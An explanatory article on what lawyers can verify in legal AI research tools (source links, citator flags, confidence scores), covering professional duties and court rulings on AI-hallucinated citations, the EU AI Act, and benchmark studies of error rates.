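# What lawyers can verify in the output of legal AI tools: source citations, confidence scores and explanations

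## How do legal AI tools produce answers with sources and scores?

Legal AI tools help lawyers research the law, draft documents and review contracts or evidence in bulk. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a very large amount of text to write by predicting what comes next. A language model on its own can cite a case that does not exist, in the correct format, and lawyers have filed such citations in court. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of research tools from the two dominant US legal research companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, mentions a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Many similar incidents have followed.

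The industry's main remedy has been the retrieval-grounded tool, which searches a collection of documents and then has a language model write an answer from what the search found. (Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) Because the tool has retrieved documents, it can attach a source link to the answer, which is a citation that opens the document or passage offered as support. Some tools add a flag for cases that are no longer good law, a confidence score, or a display of the research steps. The lawyer sees all of these on one screen, but they come from different parts of the system and carry different information.

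### What a case citation contains

Suppose a bankruptcy lawyer asks a legal AI tool whether the filing deadlines in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure are jurisdictional. If a deadline is jurisdictional, a court cannot hear a late filing, even if the other side never objects. A good answer would probably cite *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443, 447–48 & 448 n.3 (2004).

The names are those of the parties. "U.S." stands for United States Reports, the official series, or reporter, of Supreme Court opinions. The case begins on page 443 of volume 540. The pinpoint citation, or pincite, comes next and refers to pages 447 to 448 and to footnote 3 on page 448. The year of the decision comes last, in parentheses. For lower courts, the parentheses also name the court. For example, *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure Inc.*, 862 F. Supp. 632 (D. Mass. 1994) is a ruling of the federal trial court in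 Massachusetts, published in a reporter called the Federal Supplement.

A lawyer cites a case for a proposition, a statement of law or fact that the case should support. Often the proposition is the case's holding, the court's ruling on a legal question it had to answer to decide the dispute. Other remarks in the opinion, called dicta, carry less weight but look the same in a search result. In *Kontrick*, as Magesh and colleagues summarize it, the Supreme Court held that deadlines under one provision of the bankruptcy rules were not jurisdictional. A lawyer can't tell from the citation alone whether that holding applies to another deadline in the same rules.

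A holding's weight also depends on which court issued it. Supreme Court holdings on federal law are binding authority, which every lower court must follow. A federal appeals court's holdings bind the trial courts in its circuit, the group of states it covers. Elsewhere, they are persuasive authority, which a judge may choose to follow. A trial court's opinion, like the one in *Candela*, doesn't bind any other judge.

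A citator is a service that shows how later courts have treated a decision, above all whether any has overruled it. LexisNexis sells Shepard's, and Thomson Reuters offers KeyCite on its Westlaw research platform. According to *What true deep research looks like*, an undated Thomson Reuters product article, red and yellow KeyCite flags mark cases that later courts have overruled or treated negatively. The article says that analysts describe a case's history in the citing court's own words, while attorney-editors verify its direct history (later rulings in the same litigation) and add negative indirect history (criticism in other cases). If that account is right, the flags are largely the work of human editors and so are independent of the language model that wrote the answer.

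### From the question to the cited answer

*LegalBench-RAG* (2024), a benchmark for legal search, describes the standard way to prepare documents before a user asks a question. Software splits each document into short passages, called chunks, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a user asks a question, the system converts it into a vector too and retrieves the chunks with the nearest vectors.

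Many systems rewrite the question before searching. *LawCompass* (2026), a research system for legal questions, adds legal terminology and three to five related concepts, so the bankruptcy question might gain a phrase like "claim-processing rule". It then runs a keyword search and a vector search with both versions, since the original preserves what the user asked for and the rewrite includes terms the user left out. Finally, it removes duplicates and merges the results by their scores.

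The next step is ranking. In the system that *Legal-DC* (2026) describes, the first search returns 20 chunks, a second model re-ranks them, and only the top five go to the model that writes the answer. If *Kontrick* ranked sixth, the finished answer would not show that it was nearly included.

By this point each passage has a score for how well it matches the question, which is a poor guide to whether the passage states the law that applies. Magesh and colleagues point out that relevance in law does not depend on text alone. A passage with nearly the right words may come from the wrong state or decade, or cover a special situation that the client is not in. Commercial tools try to correct for this. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), written by a LexisNexis vice president, lists a boost for recent material, a ranking that uses Shepard's signals, and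 a step that pulls up high-value cases and courts. So a citator can shape an answer early on, where the user can't see it, as well as supply the flag that appears at the end.

The model then writes an answer using the surviving chunks, the question and a set of standing instructions. In *Legal-DC*, these instructions tell it to select the relevant chunks first and then answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, and a chatbot without retrieval to a closed-book one. The model can still misreport the text it is given. They warn that when a narrow rule conflicts with a broad one, the model may pass over the retrieved text and follow the broad rule, which appeared far more often in its training data. In one of their examples of failure, the version of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research they tested cited a nonexistent paragraph of the bankruptcy rules stating that deadlines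 are jurisdictional.

Legal AI tools can add source links while the model is writing or after it has finished. In one common design, each chunk in the model's input has a label, the model writes that label beside the sentence it supports, and software turns the label into a link. In the other, software adds links to the finished text. LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025) reports that this product, which lets lawyers choose among general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, takes the second approach, using Shepard's to verify and link any text it recognizes as a legal citation in a model's output. Such a link doesn't show whether the model's input included the case. In *The Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal Is Here*, Ashraf and Colbert (2026) of Thomson Reuters claim that their company's assistant draws on verified content from the first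 step of its reasoning, rather than using it afterward to check the answer.

In either design, the link can be good and the answer wrong. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case with a real citation, but a different judge wrote the opinion. Such a citation is misgrounded, meaning that the source exists but does not support the proposition attached to it. According to a 2026 column on CoCounsel by the law firm Steptoe, a link shows only that a source exists, not whether it supports the sentence, is still good law and fits the record. Lawyers can also learn something from a missing link, because LexisNexis flags for manual checking any citations it cannot link, according to *No Surprises* (Wellen, 2025).

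A citator flag, if the tool shows one, attaches to the cited case and not to the sentence that cites it. The difference matters more than it might seem. In another of the examples from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion-law standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The linked case was *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned and that happened to describe *Casey*. A lawyer who checked only the status of *Reynolds* would have found no overruling. (Thomson Reuters says that a KeyCite feature called Overruling Risk uses AI to catch this kind of thing, by flagging points of law that may rest on an overruled decision.)

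A confidence score usually comes last, when there is an answer to rate. What goes into it differs from product to product.

The newest tools can repeat these steps and vary their order. LexisNexis' *Better Legal Work Starts with AI Built Around the Lawyer* describes a loop in which the system assesses the request, chooses a capability, acts, checks the result and decides what to do next. Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?* describes a tool that drafts a research plan and searches repeatedly, refining as it goes. On the bankruptcy question, a first search might find *Kontrick* and a second might look for later cases that apply it to other deadlines. Each round still includes searching, ranking and writing, so more rounds create more opportunities for error. The system can also show the user a log of what it did.

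### Three meanings of "explainability"

People who ask for an "explainable" legal AI tool may want any of three things, and so may people who say "transparent" or "traceable".

1. **Sources for the answer.** The tool shows a document that supports what it wrote, such as page 447 of *Kontrick*.
2. **How the model reached the answer.** The tool shows which searches it ran, which passages it used, and how those passages led to this conclusion and not another.
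3. **How likely the answer is to be right.** The tool shows a percentage, or a label such as "high".

One of these can be present without the others. A model could write "not jurisdictional" from its training alone, and software could attach *Kontrick* afterward. The source would be genuine and the answer correct, but the lawyer could not learn from the link where the answer came from. A tool might also keep an accurate log of a search that missed the controlling case. And a lawyer cannot tell from a score of 90% which sentence to doubt.

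Vendors tend to blur the differences between citations, confidence scores and explanations. LexisNexis' *AI Traceability and Verification* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to trace outputs to authoritative sources, verify their accuracy and understand how conclusions were reached, which combines at least citations and explanations. *3 Ways the New "Source Link" Feature in LexisNexis Protégé Builds Trust* (Varshney, 2025) describes a feature that opens the passage in a lawyer's uploaded document that supports an AI-generated statement. This is useful, but Varshney also claims that it makes the AI's "legal logic fully visible". A supporting passage gives evidence for the statement and doesn't show how the AI reached it. Researchers have to test separately whether a citation or a displayed chain of reasoning reflects what produced the answer, a property called faithfulness.

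### What the vendors say their products show

The feature descriptions in this part come from vendors' marketing material and release notes. They are claims about what a product does and don't measure how well it does it.

Nearly all legal AI tools link to their sources, and the links have become more precise. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) describes a document-review table that can return a clause word for word; clicking on a cell opens the contract with the exact text highlighted. In *As Lawyers Face AI Switching Overload* (2026), LexisNexis promises that its Protégé assistant links findings to timestamps in deposition videos. Clio says that citations in its research assistant, Vincent, show how courts have treated an authority, so that the user can see whether it is still good law.

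Several vendors now also offer tools that check the finished answer. Thomson Reuters launched one called Verify in February 2026, according to *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026). It shows each assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages, and the Canadian version also flags assertions that may lack support. LexisNexis announced Shepard's Verify in October 2026 and says it helps lawyers assess the status of a citation, the accuracy of quotations and whether the authority supports the proposition. Clio's Authority Match marks each citation as matched, close or not found. Judging by those labels, it checks whether the citation corresponds to a real authority, which is a narrower check than the one LexisNexis describes.

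Thomson Reuters offers a research log of the questions explored, the sources consulted and the conclusions reached. Colbert adds a "citation ledger" that tracks every source the AI draws on and confirms that each "was actually read and reviewed". For a language model, "read" can hardly mean more than that the text entered its input, so the ledger would show that the system opened a source, but not that the model understood it. Thomson Reuters' *How AI is learning to work like a senior associate* says that CoCounsel also flags its own assumptions, notes missing information and finishes its research before it drafts.

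Scores are less common. Thomson Reuters' brief-writing tool shows "strength ratings" beside the legal arguments it suggests, but these rate the arguments rather than the accuracy of the text that sets them out. The clearest example of a score on an answer is the Confidence Indicator that Paxton, a legal AI startup, introduced in July 2024. It labels each answer low, medium or high. LawNext's *Paxton AI Releases Benchmarking Data Showing 94% Accuracy* (2024) reports that, according to the company, the label is based on the contextual relevance of the response, the evidence provided and the complexity of the query.

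In Paxton's own demonstration, a user writes that she needs to understand family law for a serious custody matter in Pennsylvania and New York City, and the answer is labeled low confidence. The label rises to medium when she adds facts about the parents and selects the courts of both states as sources. It rises to high when she asks directly what courts in each state consider when they decide custody. Paxton's *Confidence Indicator*, a help page for users, presents the label as a guide to refining prompts and advises that a more specific query is more likely to earn a high rating. Custody law didn't change between the queries, so the label depends at least partly on the question, and the demonstration doesn't establish that "high" reflects the probability that the answer states the law correctly.

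## What do professional rules and AI laws require?

Most rules that govern lawyers predate legal AI tools and regulate the lawyer, not the software. A lawyer must understand a tool well enough to use it, check what it produces, and take responsibility for any work that reaches a client or a court. In the United States and in England and Wales, no general rule requires a research tool to explain how it reached an answer. The main exceptions are rules for AI that courts use, chiefly those in the European Union's AI Act.

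### How much checking competence requires

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. These rules are binding only in states that adopt them, but nearly every state has based its own rules on them. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory.

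The committee wrote that the duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the specific AI tool they use can and cannot do, but not to become AI experts. A lawyer who relies on the tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach that duty. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

In the committee's example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarize a large number of long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts herself, and found the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read every contract in the full set. The committee added that less checking may be needed when a tool is designed for legal practice or used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's own experience with the tool gives her a reasonable basis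 for relying on the results.

So evidence about a tool can replace some of the checking of each answer. But the evidence has to come from the same kind of work. A tool that summarized 40 contracts correctly has shown little about whether it can find the controlling case on a bankruptcy deadline. "Designed for legal practice" is also a weak reason for trust if it stands alone, since the invented bankruptcy rule and the misattributed opinion that Magesh and colleagues found both came from products built for lawyers. (Whether a lawyer can get good evidence about a commercial tool is a separate problem.)

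The committee was stricter about court filings. Before submitting anything, lawyers must review the tool's output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct the errors. The errors the committee listed include omitting controlling authority. Source links can't reveal this omission because they only open sources the tool found.

The opinion places a duty to explain on the lawyer. A lawyer must tell a client about the use of AI if the client asks, and may have to volunteer it when the output will influence a significant decision, such as one that depends on the likely outcome of a lawsuit. The Model Rules also require lawyers to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. A lawyer who passed on a confidence score of 80% without knowing what it measured would struggle to do that.

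### What a signature certifies

In US federal trial courts, the central provision is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. An attorney who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The attorney certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule therefore covers how the attorney checked the contentions, and an answer from a reputable tool is at most one of the circumstances that bear on whether the inquiry was reasonable.

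In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, described the minimum inquiry lawyers must make. *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the ruling. Attorney Jae Lee had filed a reply brief citing only two court decisions, one of which the judges could not find. Lee explained that she had searched at length for a case to support a point she considered uncontroversial, found none, and asked ChatGPT, which supplied one.

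The judges held that Rule 11 requires attorneys, at the very least, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," the authorities they rely on. They could think of no other way to ensure that an argument was based on existing law. Lee suggested that the court warn lawyers about the new technology. The judges listed several courts that had adopted or proposed AI rules, but thought a licensed attorney did not need such a rule to know that her submissions must be accurate. They referred Lee to the court's grievance panel.

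A lawyer can check whether a case supports the proposition by reading the opinion, but not by merely clicking the link. Reading the opinion will not reveal whether a later court overruled it, so confirming "validity" presumably also requires a citator.

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) applies the same reasoning to appeals. Two immigration lawyers were responsible for briefs with nonexistent cases, false quotations and misdescribed holdings. Unlicensed law graduates had written the legal arguments, and no licensed attorney had read the cases they cited. The judges said they were not punishing anyone merely for using AI. According to the court staff's summary, lawyers violate the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not during research and drafting. The judges told lawyers to read everything cited in a filing, whether a person or AI drafted it.

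They also warned that inaccuracies may prove more dangerous in the long run than invented cases, because a quick look often will not expose them. In their own case, for example, the lawyers tried to correct the record by replacing the fictional "Eduardo v. Garland" with a real decision, *Udo v. Garland*. The lawyers had cited "Eduardo" for the idea that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to distinguish an earlier case in which they had little value. The new citation was misgrounded, and checking only whether the case exists would not have caught the error.

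The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added a policy specifically on AI to the state court rules as Part 161, effective June 1, 2026. Under the policy, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose that they did. The stated reason is that existing duties cover every submission, with or without AI. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, the advisory committee behind the proposal had similarly reasoned that the old rules already required people to review a paper before submitting it.

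Part 161 also comes with a model rule, under which anyone who uses an AI tool is expected to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must carefully review the paper they sign and "independently ensure" that nothing in it, such as a case or a statute, is invented. Their signature certifies that they have done so. But individual courts can choose whether to adopt the model rule. The court system's notice to lawyers, *New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), describes this review as a requirement of Part 161 itself, which overstates the text. In practice the difference is small, because a New York lawyer who signs a paper already certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument.

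The model rule's special certification covers fabricated material but doesn't explicitly cover a real case that fails to support the sentence citing it. A judge would have to apply the older rules to that problem.

Elsewhere, the requirements vary by judge. Hundreds of state and federal judges have issued or amended orders and guidance on AI since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). One judge in the federal Southern District of New York allows AI tools but requires filers to certify that they verified all cited sources for accuracy. Lawyers have to check their judge's rules, but such orders mostly add paperwork to an existing duty.

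### Three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher*

New York's model rule leaves open whether a second piece of software can do the "independent" checking. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in Manhattan, came close to answering that question under Rule 11 in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026).

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued many businesses for trademark infringement and other wrongs. Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue, and in June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, found that the brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist. Eight more were real but did not contain the quotations that Feldman attributed to them.

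MacMull emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to tell the court. Feldman replied that he had lost access to a legal database he used to rely on, and that his other tools had not flagged the mistakes. He also asked MacMull to run a corrected draft for him, which MacMull and the judge took as a request to check its citations. MacMull refused and wrote to the judge.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not sanction him. In his response, he invoked the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and quoted *Fahrenheit 451*. He also attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 ruling on cases invented by ChatGPT, but the words came from an article about that ruling. Feldman said he had used NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant, to confirm that he had referred to his information correctly.

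In August Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" on a New York consumer law. The volume and page numbers led to a criminal appeal and to a dispute over a federal rule on pet stores. He defended the citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search. The third result was a real case with a similar name, but it had a different citation and concerned credit reporting. The first result was the case he had meant to cite.

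Failla questioned him under oath on August 22. When she said that a quarter of the cases in his first brief were hallucinations, he put the number at 14 out of 60. He said that to check the brief, he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker from Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He suggested that the software had introduced the false citations during these checks and that he had mistaken them for corrections. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he had not had time to go.

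Failla did not believe most of this. She found that AI had generated the nonexistent cases and false quotations and that Feldman had never properly verified them. It is therefore not established that the three rounds of AI review he described took place, and the ruling is not evidence that vLex's or Paxton's checks failed.

But even if every word were true, Failla wrote, Feldman would still have violated Rule 11 because he submitted cases without reading them. On that reasoning, no number of automated checks can replace the reading that *Park* requires, even if the checks work. They can still help lawyers find the citations that most need attention.

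On February 5, 2026, Failla struck Affable's motion papers and entered default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on its defense. The amount of damages will be decided later. Failla called default judgment an extraordinary step, and 14 false citations would not normally lead to it. The judgment depended on her finding that Feldman had acted in bad faith. She weighed the harm to others, his failure to correct the errors, the pattern of misconduct and the likelihood that it would continue. She gave the most weight to the fact that he kept filing unchecked citations after she had warned him. She also wrote that the use of AI was not in itself the problem.

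After a lawyer repeatedly filed documents containing AI hallucinations, the heaviest consequence, a default judgment, fell on the client, Affable, because the law treats a lawyer's acts in a case as the client's own. Affable's remedy is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

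### Must lawyers check the other side's citations?

MacMull caught Feldman's errors within days, but in *LNU* the government's lawyers did not flag the invented cases in their answering brief. Something similar happened in the Seventh Circuit's *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), another immigration appeal, where the opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and included a made-up quotation. All three errors were in the section on the standard of review, which describes how closely an appeals court examines the decision being appealed.

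The lawyer who wrote the brief denied using AI. She thought she had copied the passage from an older brief, which she could not find. The judges considered her denial plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported an undisputed point. They admonished her publicly but took no further action. She had a duty to check the citations whether or not AI had caused the errors. *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that by June the same court had fined another lawyer $5,000 over two briefs containing material invented by ChatGPT.

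Chief Judge Brennan wrote that the government lawyers' failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", but he imposed no sanction on them.

Commentators disagree about how much to read into that sentence. An article in the National Law Review concludes that the court did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's work. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* calls diligent review of opposing citations a professional obligation. Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Wilkinson added that a court disappointed in their diligence might still deny them the relief they ask for.

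The narrower reading fits the opinion better, since the judges cited no rule that the government's lawyers had broken. Still, a lawyer who has to answer a brief has good reason to read the cases it cites. Brennan noted that checking is easier than ever, because lawyers can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis. Using these tools is compatible with *Flycatcher* as long as someone reads the cases after the software produces its report.

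### England and Wales, and Canada

In England and Wales, the leading ruling is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

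Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before using it in their work. Her examples were the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, as they would when relying on a trainee's work. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

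This duty is broader than Rule 11 in that it covers advice to clients as well as court papers. Its list of sources includes a publisher's database of judgments, and many publishers now sell an AI assistant that searches the same database. On the natural reading, the lawyer has to check the assistant's answer against the judgment itself.

Official guidance since *Ayinde* has kept to this approach. Under the guidance on AI for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, lawyers who use AI responsibly do not normally need to mention it. However, a judge may ask them to confirm that they have independently verified any research or citations that an AI chatbot helped to produce. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its own guidance the next month and also made individual barristers responsible for verification.

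In September 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, published guidelines that call for any AI tool a court uses in its decision-making to provide understandable explanations of its output. Canada's Federal Court has a separate notice on AI for parties, updated in May 2024. It requires them to declare when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content, but not to show how the tool arrived at that content.

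The difference is sensible because a lawyer's argument has to persuade a judge, who can read the cited cases and reject it, while a judge's decision binds the parties, who are entitled to know the reasons. If an AI tool shaped the decision in a way the judge cannot explain, the published reasons may not be the real ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes a similar distinction in binding law. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified largely by their intended purpose. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. A software company that sells a research tool would usually be the provider, and the court or law firm that uses it would be the deployer.

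Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The recitals, which give the reasons for the Act, cite the right to a fair trial and the risks of bias, error and opacity. They exclude purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments.

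A research tool that a law firm uses to advise clients or write briefs does not fit this description, because the firm is not a judicial authority and does not work on behalf of one, even if a judge later reads its brief. The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and not on the underlying technology. The same model could therefore be high-risk in a product for judges and fall outside Annex III in a product for law firms. A lawyer who sits as an arbitrator comes closer to fitting the description.

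Even a tool for judges may fall outside the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. How far this exemption covers legal research is debatable, because finding cases sounds preparatory but Annex III explicitly names research.

For tools that do count as high-risk, three provisions matter most.

- **Article 13** binds providers. They must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could lead to risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical ability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
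- **Article 14** also binds providers first. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under Article 26, deployers have to give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
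- **Article 86** binds deployers. It concerns people affected by a decision that the deployer based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation. The deployer must then explain the role that the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

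These duties go well beyond anything in the US rules, but they do not guarantee a faithful account of how a model reached its answer. The words "where applicable" in Article 13 allow for a system with little ability to explain its output, provided that deployers can still interpret that output. Article 86 covers the decision and the AI's part in it, so a court could perhaps satisfy it by explaining that a tool had found certain cases and that the judge had read them and decided on stated grounds, without explaining why the tool ranked those cases first.

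Article 13 would, however, require providers to tell courts how accurate their tools are. Providers often have no such duty to lawyers, so a law firm that wants to know how accurate its own research tool is has to ask the vendor or test the tool itself.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to Annex III systems, including tools for judges, from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate from August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the other two, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little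 practical effect for courts before December 2027.

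## How often are answers with source links wrong?

The most detailed independent test of the big vendors' legal research tools dates from the spring of 2024. Magesh and colleagues found a false statement or a citation that didn't support its claim in about one in six responses from LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and one in three from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Both companies have changed their products since, and the current versions don't appear to have gone through a comparable test. Later studies cover other tools and count other kinds of error, so their percentages can't show how much these two tools have improved.

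### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, prepared 202 questions and preregistered them by filing the list before running the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

Eighty questions were general legal research, including 20 from a bar exam course. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law that a good tool would correct. The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI, AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practice articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with no documents to search.

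They graded every response by hand, first for correctness and then, if it was correct, for groundedness. Any false information made a response incorrect, but a partial answer could still count as correct. A correct response was grounded if its key propositions had valid citations, misgrounded if a cited source did not support the proposition or did not apply, and ungrounded if the citations were missing.

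The paper's example is the right to same-sex marriage. A response that says the US Constitution protects this right is correct. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognized the right, it is also grounded. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is still correct but misgrounded.

In this study, a hallucination is any response that is incorrect or misgrounded. Vendors have used the word more narrowly. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, the preprint of the study, quotes LexisNexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true as long as every link opens a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet that standard even if it linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

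| Tool | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete (refused, irrelevant or uncited) | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 | about half |

The last column is calculated from the other three. It comes closest to showing a lawyer how likely a finished answer with links is to be wrong, because it leaves out refusals, which don't mislead anyone. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often failed to answer.

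GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, which takes the figure from a chart in the study. GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its rate. Even so, Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

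Westlaw's 33% is the share of responses with at least one false statement, not the share of sentences that were wrong. Its responses averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement. They also take longer to check. Some of the grades are debatable too. A fourth person regraded 48 of the responses without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade to 85% of them.

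Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and don't claim to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. A firm whose lawyers ask mostly routine questions might see fewer errors. But the tools also hallucinated on less tricky questions, and hallucination rates stayed high for general research.

### The vendors' objections and the changes since

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both disputed the Stanford findings. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal testing showed a lower error rate, and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. A LexisNexis press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), said the study found that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. LLRX also quotes a blog that criticizes the companies for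 relying on internal data they had not made public.

Their better argument is that the products have changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the researchers finished testing it, and Protégé followed in January 2025. Thomson Reuters launched its current CoCounsel in August 2025. The company's *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) describes adding Deep Research to its Canadian service. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, July 2026) announced a language model called Thomson and claimed, based on the company's own benchmark results, that it competes with the strongest models on the market.

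LLRX reasonably advises reading the Stanford study with caution in 2026, but a newer product doesn't necessarily have a lower error rate, and errors from current tools still reach the courts. In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after the August 2025 launch. Every authority in the brief was real. The lawyer had left staff to supervise the AI's work. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for some propositions and not checking them.

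Such cases can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers wrote with the same tools. The running totals often quoted in articles on this subject have the same problem. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. If more people used the tools or more judges checked for hallucinations, that total would grow even if the tools stayed just as reliable.

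### Newer tests of commercial tools

*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, is similar in size to the Stanford test. In July 2025, the company put 200 questions on US law to three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had written it.

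The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. ChatGPT also worked from sources it had looked up, because it searched the web by default. The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for "authoritativeness", which measures whether citations are relevant and valid. When Vals AI combined these scores with a lower-weighted score for presentation, the AI products received 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which lost points when they left out parts of the reference answer.

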